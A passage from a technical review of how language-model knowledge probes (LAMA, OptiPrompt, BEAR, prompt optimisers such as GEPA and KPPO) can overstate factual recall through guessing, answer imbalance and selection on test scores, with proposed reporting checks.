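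One company accounts for 37.5% of the record-label answers. AutoPrompt evidently didn't find that company and scored 4.2%, worse than the hand-written prompt. OptiPrompt scored 45.5%, but it got only seven more hard facts right than the hand-written prompt, and that gain may be noise. A common rule of thumb treats a net change as real if it exceeds about twice the square root of the number of changed answers. By that rule, a net gain of seven is real only if no more than about a dozen hard facts changed in either direction.

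The result for **religion** is mixed. The 254 easy facts all share the most common answer, and OptiPrompt got 97% of them right. It also got 116 of the 219 hard facts right. A prompt that always gave the most common answer would miss all of the hard facts, so OptiPrompt must be using the subject somehow.

Part of the gain on religion comes from fixing the prompt's wording. When Cao and colleagues added ten example facts to the hand-written prompt on BERT-large, precision on religion rose by 33.2 points, and every newly correct answer had also changed type. LPAQA's prompt, which scored 59.8% overall and 35.6% on the hard facts, is therefore a fairer baseline than the hand-written one. OptiPrompt beats it by 16.7 points overall and 17.4 on the hard facts, but it's still unclear how much of this gain comes from names that suggest a religion.

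The continent relation looks similar. Most of the overall gain comes from places in Antarctica, but of the 270 places on other continents, OptiPrompt got 137 right and the hand-written prompt got eight.

The gain on citizenship comes largely from repairing the prompt, because the hand-written sentence wasn't worded to elicit a country. LPAQA's plain "is a citizen of" comes within 5.6 points of OptiPrompt. On the easy facts the two are nearly level, at 74.7% and 75.1%. On the hard facts, LPAQA's prompt scores 31.9%, OptiPrompt 39.0% and AutoPrompt 43.1%. Favoring common answers explains little of this accuracy, since always giving the most common country would score about 10%. BERT may have recalled many of the citizenships or inferred them from the names, and the controls can't separate the two.

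The controls explain the gain on **administrative location** least. This relation links a place to the district, state or other unit that contains it. The random model got almost nothing right, and fine-tuning a random network reached only 0.6%. About four-fifths of the extra correct answers are on hard facts.

Word type doesn't look like the main cause either. When Cao and colleagues added examples on BERT-large, the share of answers with the right type rose by 11.7 points, but precision fell by 12.9 points. However, the type was "community", which is so broad that OptiPrompt may still have learned something useful about type, such as whether LAMA usually expects a town, a county or a state. BERT can also still use cues in place names. Better recall is a reasonable explanation for this gain, and the next step would be to retest it with balanced answers.

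Tuning produced no gain to explain on **place of birth** or **capital of**. "Was born in" was already a good prompt for place of birth, and tuning on 800 facts did not improve on it. On capital of, tuning reduced the number of correct answers by a net 40.

### Why subtracting the random-model score fails

Subtracting the random-model score from the tuned score is not a good way to measure recall. For native language, OptiPrompt scored 86.8% and the random model 60.1%, a difference of 26.7 points. The hand-written prompt scored 72.2% without tuning, so if that difference measured recall, tuning would have destroyed most of what BERT could recall. Yet precision on the hard facts rose slightly with tuning, from 64.4% to 67.6%.

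The subtraction also takes away recalled facts that happen to be guessable. Let $T$ be the tuned score, $G$ the share of facts that guessing gets right, and $K$ the share that the tuned prompt gets right through recall. If every right answer comes from one source or the other, then

$$T-G\;\le\;K\;\le\;T$$

Subtraction gives the lower end of this range. For native language, the range is 26.7% to 86.8%, which is too wide to be very useful.

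Even the lower end is valid only if $G$ includes every guess the tuned prompt can make, and a random network may miss many of them. The manufacturer relation is the worst case. OptiPrompt scored 87.3% on the trained model and 8.9% on the random one, so subtraction gives 78.4 points of recall. Fine-tuning the random network instead of tuning a prompt raises its score to 70.2%, because it learns to connect product names with their makers. Subtracting that from the same 87.3% leaves 17.1 points. When only the embeddings are random, fine-tuning reaches 80.0%, which leaves 7.3 points.

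Selectivity, a similar subtraction that Hewitt and Liang proposed for probes, can also mislead. In part-of-speech tests by Li and colleagues on the trained GPT-2, the tuned prefix had a selectivity of 19.8 points, against 40.8 for a simple linear classifier, so the prefix looked more prone to learning the task by itself. But on a GPT-2 with random weights, the classifier looked more prone, because it labelled 38.8% of words correctly while the prefix reached 13.1%, barely above always giving the most common tag.

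Comparing two prompts on the hard facts avoids this arithmetic, because both are tested on the same questions with the same trained model. For native language, OptiPrompt gained 133 easy facts and 10 hard ones. The model may recall some of the 133, but the gain is little evidence of that.

### What the average hides

With OptiPrompt, few of the 41 relations gained close to the average of 17.5 points. The median gain was 12.1 points, and four relations scored lower than with the hand-written prompt. Replacing just five hand-written prompts, each of which scored below 1% on BERT-base, accounts for 37% of the average gain. Those prompts were for religion, genre, citizenship, position played and occupation.

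An overall gain can even hide worse performance on the facts that are hardest to guess:

| Relation | All facts, hand-written → OptiPrompt | Hard facts, hand-written → OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 7.6 → 23.6 | 7.5 → 1.4 |
| Original network | 20.9 → 36.0 | 15.7 → 9.1 |
| Official language | 54.6 → 58.6 | 57.3 → 51.2 |

The employer and developer relations follow the same pattern. On instruments, the tuned prompt got 88.1% of the easy facts right and almost none of the others, so the hand-written prompt, though poor, is better for finding out what a particular musician plays.

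Splitting the facts into easy and hard doesn't solve the problem if the results are then averaged over relations. The relation "capital of" has one easy fact, which the hand-written prompt got right and OptiPrompt got wrong. That fact counts as much towards the average on easy facts as all 668 about native languages together.

### Errors that change the verdict

A low KL divergence from the gold answers is a reason to look further, but it does not prove overfitting. Cao and colleagues treated it as proof with the mined prompts for citizenship and work location, which both score above 40%. However, always giving the most common answer would score only about 10% for citizenship and 15% for work location, so neither prompt can get most of its score by repeating one answer.

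Choosing a prompt by its test score is a more common mistake, and it can produce an apparent gain where there is none. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) compared about 12 LAMA and LPAQA prompts per relation on nine GPT-type models. Prompts chosen with five example facts scored 5 to 7 points lower than the prompts that did best on held-out facts. Some of that difference arises because some prompts are better, and some of it is luck. If 12 prompts each had a true precision of 40% and made independent errors, the best would be expected to score about 47% on 120 test facts. Real prompts tend to fail on the same facts, so the inflation would be smaller.

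The size of this effect can be estimated. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, calculated the gain that the best of $N$ prompts would show by chance:

$$B(N)=\mathbb{E}_0\Big[\max_{i\le N}\hat\Delta_i\Big]$$

Here $\hat\Delta_i$ is the measured gain of prompt $i$ over the starting prompt, and $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average if no prompt were truly better. They estimated this average by resampling the test examples 4,000 times, each time subtracting every prompt's observed gain and recording the largest value left. Their task was to detect toxic comments, scored by accuracy on whichever identity group had the lowest. The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected by chance. Chance gains of this size can't explain 43.5 points on position played, but they could easily account for a three-point difference on hard facts.

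Feeding test questions to the optimiser distorts the result far more. In a diagnostic run by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser saw the test examples and 73.4% when it didn't. Even without this leak, a small tuning set can exaggerate a gain. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose its prompt on 24 tasks and then tested it on 500 that shared no topic with them. The prompt still helped, but less than on the original 24. The paper attributes the smaller gain to selection on a small, noisy sample.

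The opposite error is to conclude that BERT lacks the facts because a prompt failed a check. The verdict on position played concerns the gain from tuning, and BERT does have some information about players. With typed scoring, the hand-written prompt made it call the ice hockey player Vladislav Tretiak a midfielder, but after Xu and colleagues subtracted the prompt's bias, it correctly answered "goaltender". On the capital of relation, BERT-base lost at least 40 right answers when OptiPrompt's vectors replaced the hand-written sentence, so the tuned prompt's failures on those questions don't show that the information was missing.

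Sometimes a model's correct answer is marked wrong because LAMA accepts only one answer per question, even where several are true. Wiland and colleagues point out that for "Germany shares a border with [blank]", LAMA counts Poland as correct and Denmark as wrong. On such a relation, tuning can raise a prompt's score by steering the model toward whichever true answers LAMA accepts, and a prompt that loses points may be producing other true answers.

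### What to report

Marchenko and Somov recommend giving the number of prompts tried and the chance baseline next to the best gain. Mitra and Mahmud recommend counts of answers gained and lost. For a tuned factual prompt, a useful report would contain these figures for each relation, with averages only as a supplement:

- the model version, the list of permitted answers, and the number of tuning and test facts
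- precision for the hand-written prompt, the best readable rewording and the tuned prompt, all in the same set-up and with typed scoring as well
- how many prompts and random starts the researchers tried, which facts they used to choose among them, and the gain expected by chance
- the score from always giving the most common tuning answer, and how often the tuned prompt gives that answer
- the number of answers gained and lost, separately for easy and hard facts
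- precision on a balanced test set, for the hand-written and tuned prompts alike
- the score of each control, with a description of what it randomised and whether it tuned a prompt or the whole network

For record label, the published tables supply about half of this. There are 429 test facts, 195 of them easy. The hand-written prompt got 41 right, LPAQA's prompt got 27 and OptiPrompt's got 195, while always giving the most common answer in the tuning data would get 161. On the 234 hard facts, the hand-written prompt got 29 right and OptiPrompt's got 36. The tables don't show how many of those 29 OptiPrompt's prompt also got right, or how either prompt does on this relation when every label is equally common.

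## Applying the checks to generative models and automatic prompt optimisers

Researchers designed most of these checks for BERT and its single-token blanks. Current language models write from left to right, and another language model often tunes their prompts by rewriting the instructions in words. Both changes affect what the checks can show.

### Answers with several tokens

LAMA's rule that every answer must be a single token works badly for other models. Wiland and colleagues calculated that RoBERTa-base splits the answers to 62.9% of LAMA's facts into several tokens, including every answer about musical instruments. A single-token test of that model would exclude these facts.

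A left-to-right model also can't use any words after the blank. One solution is to put the blank last. Another is to show the model a few completed examples and let it write an answer of any length. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) does this with several generative models and measures F1, which combines precision with the share of correct answers found. The best F1 score it reports is 52.9% on LAMA but 17.6% on its own broader set of facts, which includes longer answers and literal values.

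A copy of the model with random weights is an even weaker control for generative models, because it has to produce several correct tokens in a row, which makes lucky answers rarer. A trained model can also follow a prompt such as "the answer is usually Antarctica", but a random network can't. Such a prompt could score about 72% on LAMA's continents with the trained model and almost nothing with the random copy, and subtracting the second score from the first would count nearly all those guesses as recall. Shuffling the objects and tuning again on the trained model would expose the problem.

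### Ranking complete sentences with BEAR

BEAR avoids the blank altogether by comparing complete sentences, one for each possible answer:

$$\hat o=\arg\max_{o\in A_r}\sum_{i}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $A_r$ is the set of possible answers for relation $r$, and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the sentence containing answer $o$. In Wiland and colleagues' example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, higher than the same sentence with Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) or Buenos Aires (−9.8). The sum includes any words after the answer, so the answer can be anywhere in the sentence. For BERT, the program hides the tokens one at a time and adds up similar scores.

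Adding the log-probabilities of a word's pieces works better than averaging them. Suppose a model gives the three pieces of "souvenir" probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, and the single token "gift" 0.05. "Gift" is about ten times as likely, but "souvenir" has the higher average because its last piece is almost certain given the first two.

Besides balancing the answers, Wiland and colleagues removed subjects whose names resemble the answer, and for most relations they chose the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. Random guessing scores 4.7%. BERT-base scored 18.4%, GPT-2 XL 26.2% and Llama 2 7B 62.4%, averaged over three wordings per relation.

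Wording seems to matter less for the newer models. When Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of X is Y" with a sentence about the seat of government, accuracy fell by about 80% for BERT-base but did not fall for the Llama 2 models. If this holds for other relations, tuning has fewer badly worded prompts to fix.

Wiland and colleagues did not tune any prompts, but their larger collection of 40,916 facts could supply tuning examples. Names that hint at an answer without resembling it would still help a model guess. The method also needs the probability of every token, which providers of closed models often withhold. In *LM-Pub-Quiz*, Ploner, Wiland and colleagues offer the scoring program as open-source software with a public leaderboard.

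### What a model's confidence adds

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* used BEAR to test calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. It converts the sentence scores into probabilities that add up to one and takes the highest as the model's confidence. In the Uganda example, the confidence in Kampala is 65%. A second measure uses five wordings:

$$C(\hat o)=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathbb{1}(\hat o_j=\hat o)\,c_j$$

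Here $\hat o_j$ is the model's answer to wording $j$, $c_j$ is its confidence in that answer, and the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is one if the answer matches the final choice $\hat o$ and zero otherwise. If the model answers "Kampala" to three of the five wordings, each with 65% confidence, the combined confidence is 39%.

The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, after sorting the answers by confidence into 20 equal groups.

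| Model | Accuracy | Error with one wording | Error with five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.1 | 45.4 | 21.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 42.8 | 15.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.0 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

Most of the 29 models were overconfident, and BERT-base was far more so than the larger generative models. The paper suggests that calibration improves mainly because accuracy does, which would mean that the more accurate models are not much better at giving low confidence to their wrong answers.

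A model can be well calibrated without recalling any facts. If a prompt makes it answer "Antarctica" with 72% confidence for every place, it is perfectly calibrated on LAMA's continent questions, because that answer is correct 72% of the time. On a balanced test, the same prompt would make it badly overconfident. If a tuned prompt raises confidence on a balanced test without raising accuracy, it has probably just strengthened a preference for certain answers. The five-wording measure can't be applied directly to a prompt made of tuned vectors, because nobody knows how to paraphrase one.

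### Many prompts for every fact

Zhao and colleagues combined MyriadLAMA's 100 prompts per relation with alternative names for the subjects, which gave about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 questions. They chose prompts at random, calculated the accuracy and repeated this 50,000 times so that no single prompt's bias would determine the score.

For generative models, they added an instruction to predict the missing word and counted an answer as right if it contained the gold object. They also tried putting four solved examples in the prompt. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

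| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy | Range over random choices of prompts | Share of one-word answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 26.0 | 47.5 |
| Four from any relation | 48.2 | 22.5 | 82.5 |
| Four from the same relation | 62.9 | 12.2 | 90.6 |
| Four from the same relation in the same wording | 66.2 | 2.9 | 93.0 |

Zhao and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence of a gap between what the model has memorised and what it can recall. The first 14.3 points of the rise support this well. Examples drawn from all 41 relations reveal very little about the common answers to any one relation, so they probably help by showing the model the task.

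The next 14.7 points are more ambiguous, because examples from the same relation reveal which answers are common. MyriadLAMA starts from LAMA-UHN, where answers are as unevenly distributed as in LAMA. If one answer covers 60% of a relation's facts, at least one of four random examples will have that answer 97% of the time. The examples also show what kind of word the answer should be, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

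Choosing the best wording gains much less when the prompt includes examples. For Llama 3 8B without examples, the average prompt scored 34.3% and the best prompt for each relation scored 71.0%. With four examples in the same wording, the figures were 72.7% and 77.3%. The maximum gain from choosing among these prompts therefore fell from 36.7 points to 4.6. Some of that gain is luck, because Zhao and colleagues picked the best prompts by their test scores.

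They also counted the facts that at least one prompt got right, which was 87.6% for Llama 3 8B without examples. They use this figure to approximate the upper limit of what the model contains, but a model that guesses gets a very large number of attempts at each fact. If each of 100 prompts had an independent 3% chance of a lucky answer, at least one would succeed for 95% of the facts. Real prompts tend to repeat the same wrong answers, so guessing inflates the figure less than this, but 87.6% still can't be read as the share of facts the model has stored.

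### Subtracting prompt bias from Llama 2

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tried their bias subtraction on Llama 2 7B. They moved the blank to the end of each sentence and repeated the subtraction for every token of the answer. The table gives precision before and after the subtraction.

| Test set | Hand-written prompts | LPAQA prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WIKI-UNI (balanced) | 27.5 → 31.9 | 26.4 → 30.9 |
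| LAMA | 51.9 → 48.4 | 49.2 → 48.0 |
| LAMA-UHN | 46.7 → 43.5 | 45.8 → 43.8 |

The changes for the hand-written prompts are about as large as on BERT-base, so the wording of a prompt can still affect the output of a model with far more weights. As with BERT, the lower LAMA score alone is not evidence of overfitting.

Xu and colleagues did not test AutoPrompt or OptiPrompt on Llama 2, so these results don't show how much of a tuned prompt's gain would remain on that model. The LPAQA prompts, which Jiang and colleagues had selected for BERT, did slightly worse than the hand-written ones on all three tests, so any advantage they had on BERT did not carry over.

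### Correcting a score for guessing

When a test offers a fixed set of answers, a simple formula estimates how many the model knew. Suppose it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of $c$. Its accuracy is then $k+(1-k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives

$$k=\frac{\text{accuracy}-c}{1-c}$$

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, applied this to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They asked it which disease a drug is linked to, offering the true disease and four random ones. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article doesn't mention, the model was right 25.1% of the time. With five options, $c$ is 20%, so the model had stored about 6.4% of these facts, and most of its correct answers were guesses. There were about 1,600 such facts, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 4% to 9% for the stored share.

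The result depends heavily on the assumption that guesses are spread evenly. If the model guessed correctly 25% of the time by favouring well-known diseases, the estimate would fall to 0.1%. If its preferences were misleading and only 15% of its guesses were right, the estimate would rise to 12%.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that guessing can do much better than chance. Rayeed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of typically 14 related diseases, and the model chose a correct one 35.9% of the time. Ignoring the drug and always choosing the disease with the most research abstracts succeeded 46.8% of the time.

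The formula is safer when answers are balanced, because a guess that ignores the subject then succeeds at the chance rate on average. On BEAR, the formula lowers Llama 2 7B's score only from 62.4% to 60.5%, and BERT-base's from 18.4% to 14.4%. Guesses based on the subject's name can still beat chance, so even the corrected scores may overstate what the models know. On LAMA's lopsided relations, setting $c$ to one divided by the number of possible answers would make it far too low.

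### Optimisers that write instructions

Newer tuning methods use a language model to review a prompt's failures and write a better version. The new prompt is readable, but it can also contain the answers to the tuning questions. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* tested whether this happens with GEPA, an optimiser that uses written feedback and full records of an agent's actions to propose changes to the agent's instructions.

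The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, searched a fixed collection of documents and wrote a report with citations. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored up to one point, depending mainly on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims. GEPA had 24 tasks to learn from and another 24 validation tasks for choosing the best prompt. The held-out tasks were on other topics, so an answer memorised during tuning couldn't help.

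| Run | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |
| Mean | 0.213 | 0.107 |

In the first run, the validation score overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6. Memorisation looked like the obvious explanation, because nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions, answers and web addresses.

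However, the key apparently didn't help. On the 24 questions GEPA had learned from, the prompt gained 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. The paper therefore attributes the gap to noisy selection, not memorisation. With only 24 questions, a modest benefit from the key could have gone unnoticed. But a version without the key still gained 0.047 on 100 new tasks, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt, and the difference was within the noise.

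Much of the gain seems to have come from general rules, such as putting the answer first and checking that each source supports its claim. The held-out score rose by 0.075 when GEPA received separate feedback on each part of the citations, but fell by 0.021 when it received a single overall score, though that comparison used only two runs of each version.

These results are weak evidence of how many stored facts a tuned prompt can retrieve. The agent could look up its answers, and it already got 92% of the training questions right with the original prompt, so the key had few wrong answers to fix. A model without a search tool would probably benefit much more from a key if the same questions came up again.

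For factual recall, the testing method is more useful than the numbers, but a split by topic would not stop a prompt from learning common answers shared across topics. The test also needs either balanced answers or, as in Qin and Eisner's control, no answers in common with the tuning set. In either case, several runs and a careful reading of the final prompt are worthwhile.

### Prompts that supply the facts

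Some optimisers deliberately put facts into the prompt. Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Elicitation*, argue that no rewording can retrieve a fact the model never learned. They first tested three optimisers that only try to draw out abilities the model already has, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on 15 question-answering benchmarks that require specialist knowledge. When the original instruction was clear, these optimisers helped very little and sometimes made results worse. A revised prompt could also score higher on validation questions while the model still failed on the cases that had led to the revision.

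KPPO uses a second language model to identify the knowledge missing from each batch of failures and add it to the prompt as notes arranged by topic. KPPO keeps new versions of the prompt that produce more correct answers on recent examples. If two versions improve by the same amount, it chooses the one that changes fewer results. In its developers' tests, KPPO beat the other optimisers by about 6% on average.

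That is a sensible way to build a useful system, but the score no longer measures what the answering model has stored, because some of the facts now come from the second model or the training examples. A note about a drug can help with new questions about that drug, so the gain isn't necessarily overfitting. By the definitions used here, such a note is new information in the prompt, and a probe of stored knowledge has to exclude it.

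GEPA's answer key shows that an optimiser can add facts without being told to, so any prompt written by an optimiser needs checking. One test is to delete the notes about a subject and ask the question again. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need the notes. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the notes may have supplied the fact or only reminded the model of it. Making a note false would show whether the model follows the prompt, but a model may repeat a false note even when it has stored the right answer. The clearest evidence of what the model has stored is therefore its answers to questions the prompt doesn't cover.
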